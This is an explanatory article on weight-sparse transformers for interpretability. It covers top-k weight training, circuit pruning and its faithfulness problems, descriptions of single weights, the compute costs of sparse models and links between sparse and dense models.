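Splitting a trained network into cleaner units is difficult, partly because ordinary training doesn't limit how many connections the network can have. Training can instead be changed so that most weights end up at exactly zero, which leaves far fewer connections to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers that predict Python code. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

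### Keeping only the largest weights

The method adds one operation after each training step. If $W$ is a weight matrix and $\Delta W$ is the usual update, then

$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{Top}_k(W + \Delta W)$$

where $\mathrm{Top}_k$ keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. The training algorithm still calculates an update for every weight, including those at zero, so a connection can come back if its update is large enough. At the start $k$ covers the whole matrix, and it normally falls steadily over the first half of training.

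Gao and colleagues also make this operation leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights, because otherwise more neurons would become permanently inactive. They apply the same sparsity to the token embedding. The main exception is a full table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

Sparse weights greatly simplify a structural map, because two neurons are directly connected only if the earlier one writes to a coordinate of the residual stream that the later one reads. Most of these models have 2,048 coordinates, so two neurons that each used four at random would have a coordinate in common less than 1% of the time.

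The coordinates of the residual stream also become meaningful, unlike in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would spread each neuron's few weights over many coordinates and destroy the sparsity. Researchers can therefore try to interpret each coordinate, which Gao and colleagues call a residual channel.

Training a network to have few connections probably doesn't guarantee that it has no interference weights, although the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the method as a straightforward way to be sure of this. A nonzero weight isn't necessarily useful, and Gao and colleagues found that their models still spread some concepts over several units that also have other functions.

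### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string. Although the sparse wiring exists before anyone chooses a task, the researchers found their published circuits by choosing a task first, as in ordinary circuit analysis.

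The nodes of a circuit are neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and points where a component reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers give each one a mask $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes. A removed node takes its average activation $\bar x_i$ over the training text:

$$x_i \rightarrow m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar x_i$$

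They then search for the masks that minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each node. The standard target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicts code about equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged the sparse model's performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

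The factor of 16 may overstate the difference, because Gao and colleagues mainly measure size by counting edges. A dense model has every edge its architecture allows, so its circuits have many edges even if they have few nodes. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), deleting 70% and 90% of an image transformer's weights after training gave circuits with about three and nine times fewer weights, respectively, which is roughly what the deletion alone would produce. But at the same fidelity, these circuits generally had slightly more nodes than the original model's circuits.

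Training with sparse weights seems to do more than that. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main comparison on two-layer models trained on simple English stories, but counted nodes instead. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

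### How one model closes a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. It begins with two neurons in the first MLP, both of which read the code for the opening quotation mark:

- One neuron detects quotation marks, and its output is positive for both single and double ones.
- The other neuron distinguishes the two types, and its output is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

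A single attention head in layer 10 takes its key from the detector's output and its value from the other neuron's output. At the end of the string, the head's query is a roughly constant positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark. It then copies the value from that mark, which favours a double closing mark if positive and a single one if negative.

Suppose the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at the other 99 tokens, and the query is 2. The attention score is then 10 at the mark and 0 elsewhere, so the mark gets over 99% of the attention. If the value at the mark is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, the head writes almost exactly that value at the end of the string.

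To test whether the query is constant across all kinds of training text, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value. This raised the loss about a sixth as much as removing the head's output did, so treating the query as constant is a good approximation but not an exact one.

The two neurons and the head's channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few edges, the researchers are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without choosing a task first. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they interpreted. The circuit that tracks a variable's type has 100 such edges, and the one that counts brackets has 283, or 1,500 including the parts left out of the simplified description. The researchers chose all three circuits because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each.

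The bracket circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, led to the prediction that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in ten tokens.

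The complete model does make this mistake. Putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list also makes it close the list twice. These tests are stronger evidence than the circuit's low task loss because they use new inputs and the complete model.

### The cost of sparse weights

For a fixed total number of parameters, sparser models have smaller circuits but predict code less well. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes circuits smaller and predictions better, because each connection can go in more places. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a challenge.

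Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as equally capable dense ones. The fastest parts of a graphics card multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix. Training also calculates updates for weights that will stay at zero. Better software could narrow this gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised hardware couldn't make this kind of sparse model as efficient as a dense one. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

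### Describing single weights

Because a sparse model has relatively few connections, researchers can also study them one at a time without choosing a task. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when each weight matters across the whole range of training text. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large body of text, and recorded how much its predictions changed at every token. They then had a language model use the places with the largest changes to write short rules for when the weight matters. The rules were small computer programs that could check the current token and up to eight tokens on either side.

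To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule was true. If $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_0$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight present only where rule $f$ holds, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L}{L_0 - L}$$

They also calculated the recovery with the weight present only where the rule was false. A rule passed if the first recovery was at least 0.75, the second was at most 0.25, and the rule was true at no more than half of all positions. The last condition rules out descriptions like "almost everywhere".

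Removing one weight from Gao and colleagues' model changes the loss by 0.0004. Restoring the weight only at the words "import" and "from" undoes the whole change, while restoring it everywhere else undoes none of it.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared this model with Drori's sparse and dense story models and with Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. In an initial check on new text, 17–35% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had a rule that passed, compared with 5–9% in the dense models. They then scored each weight on ten separate samples of text and required its score to stay reliably high. Between 12% and 31% of weights in the sparse models passed this stricter test, but almost none in the dense models did.

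The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and were trained on the same stories. Gao and colleagues' model has the higher pass rate of the two sparse models, but it was trained on Python code, which may be easier to describe with short rules than English is. Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

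Individual weights can reveal details that a neuron's overall activity doesn't show. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, some of which matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its input weights excite it on those verbs, while others inhibit it on similar words such as "thought" and "believed". The inhibiting weights help explain why the neuron is so specific, which would be hard to tell from the texts that activate it most.

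More than two thirds of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description. Some have effects too small to measure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim left out 66 of the speech-verb neuron's 86 input weights for this reason. Other weights may depend on the meaning of a passage or on something much earlier in the text, which the rules can't express. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, a rule that used only the current token failed badly, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. Including tokens up to eight positions back solved the problem.

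Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, such as at the word "import", and not what the weight contributes there or which later weights use its signal. Removing weights one at a time can also miss connections that have backups. Researchers would still have to combine the labels for individual connections into an account of what the network computes.

### Circuits that misrepresent the model

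Drori's main concern is that a small, readable circuit may work differently from the model it came from. To test how easily pruning finds a circuit, Drori invented a task the model had no reason to know. The correct next word after a sentence beginning "when rita went to the woods" was "when", or "is" if the name was male. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that chose the right word over 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "she" or "he", took about ten nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the invented task took more nodes, but 30 is still very few for a behaviour the model never learned.

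Circuits for sensible tasks could be misleading too. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly from the end of the sentence to the name, and used this to choose the pronoun. The pruned circuit included the head but none of the nodes that direct its attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the nodes it kept were almost inactive except on names. Other nodes changed their meaning after pruning, such as one that was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit.

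The most worrying result is that pruning can produce circuits that follow a different rule from the model's. Drori pruned the model on sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. The two people in these sentences always had different genders, so choosing the opposite gender to the second name worked just as well. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On sentences where both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits almost always chose the wrong one.

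Normalisation can make pruned circuits score misleadingly well. Removing most nodes shortens the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation scales up whatever remains. A few nodes that each contribute slightly to the right answer can then look sufficient. Holding the normalisation factor at its original value made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalise better in one model but worse in another, so it doesn't fully solve the problem.

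This is limited evidence about the original circuits because the experiments treated removed nodes differently. Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori thinks averages might have been more faithful, but would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for choosing a pronoun. A commenter on Drori's post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, because their own team had generally found the opposite.

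Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with its value from random training text. They argued that using averages instead was still unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because putting a model in an unusual state should usually harm its performance. This argument is reasonable for a randomly chosen set of nodes, but pruning searches an enormous number of sets and keeps those that perform well, so it can find the rare cases where an unusual state helps.

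Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen similar problems there and suggested accepting a circuit only if it still works under the most damaging combination of removals. Bushnaq and colleagues require something similar of their decompositions during training. Drori would like to see whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under a better test of faithfulness, and this should be settled before anyone relies on the factor of 16.

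The objection is to the pruning method, and Drori says it has little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. Predictions based on the bracket circuit held in the complete model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid the problem almost entirely because they remove only one weight at a time and leave the rest of the network intact.

### What sparse wiring tells us about dense models

Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models solve problems in similar ways, so that a circuit found in one suggests what to look for in the other. There is some evidence that they do. As expected from the bracket circuit, dense models of similar ability also closed long nested lists incorrectly. Many of the same tokens are hard for both sparse and dense models to predict, and the overlap is about as large as between two dense models trained from different random starts. But two models can make the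 same mistakes for different reasons, and neither finding comes from comparing the models' connections.

Gao and colleagues linked the two kinds of model more directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and a decoder, which converts them back. They also trained mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, to match the dense model's predictions.

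The researchers then changed one channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. Changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In another task, changing a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a similar but weaker effect. So the bridges correspond to directions in the dense model that influence these choices, but the dense model could use those directions through quite different connections. The researchers call the results preliminary, and the results cover only two tasks, each with a node chosen by hand.

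Even if the two models carry out the same steps, their neurons are unlikely to match one to one. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) studied this in the preprint *Sparse Transformer*, using a model with ordinary weights in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at a time. When they trained a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. A single virtual weight between two dense neurons could therefore reflect up to 22,500 relations between sparse neurons. An ordinary model trained from scratch might organise its neurons differently, but this result is a good reason not to transfer a sparse model's wiring diagram directly to a dense one.

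Sparse models can still help check the methods people apply to dense ones, since their units are known and comparatively easy to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on one layer of their model, with as many units as the layer had neurons. The neurons' write vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with their best matches in the transcoder, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. Even so, a map of virtual weights between the transcoder's units would differ noticeably from the map between the real neurons.

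It may also be possible to make the connections of a dense model sparse after training. In another preprint, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from only a few coordinates and writes to only a few. The method used less than 1% of the text used to train a transcoder of similar accuracy, and its circuits typically needed fewer connections. Yan and colleagues tried it on single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and on all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small.

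They still chose the units in each circuit by their effect on a task. Factoring the matrices also leaves the coordinates of the dense model's stream largely arbitrary, so a unit that reads only five coordinates may not detect anything simple.
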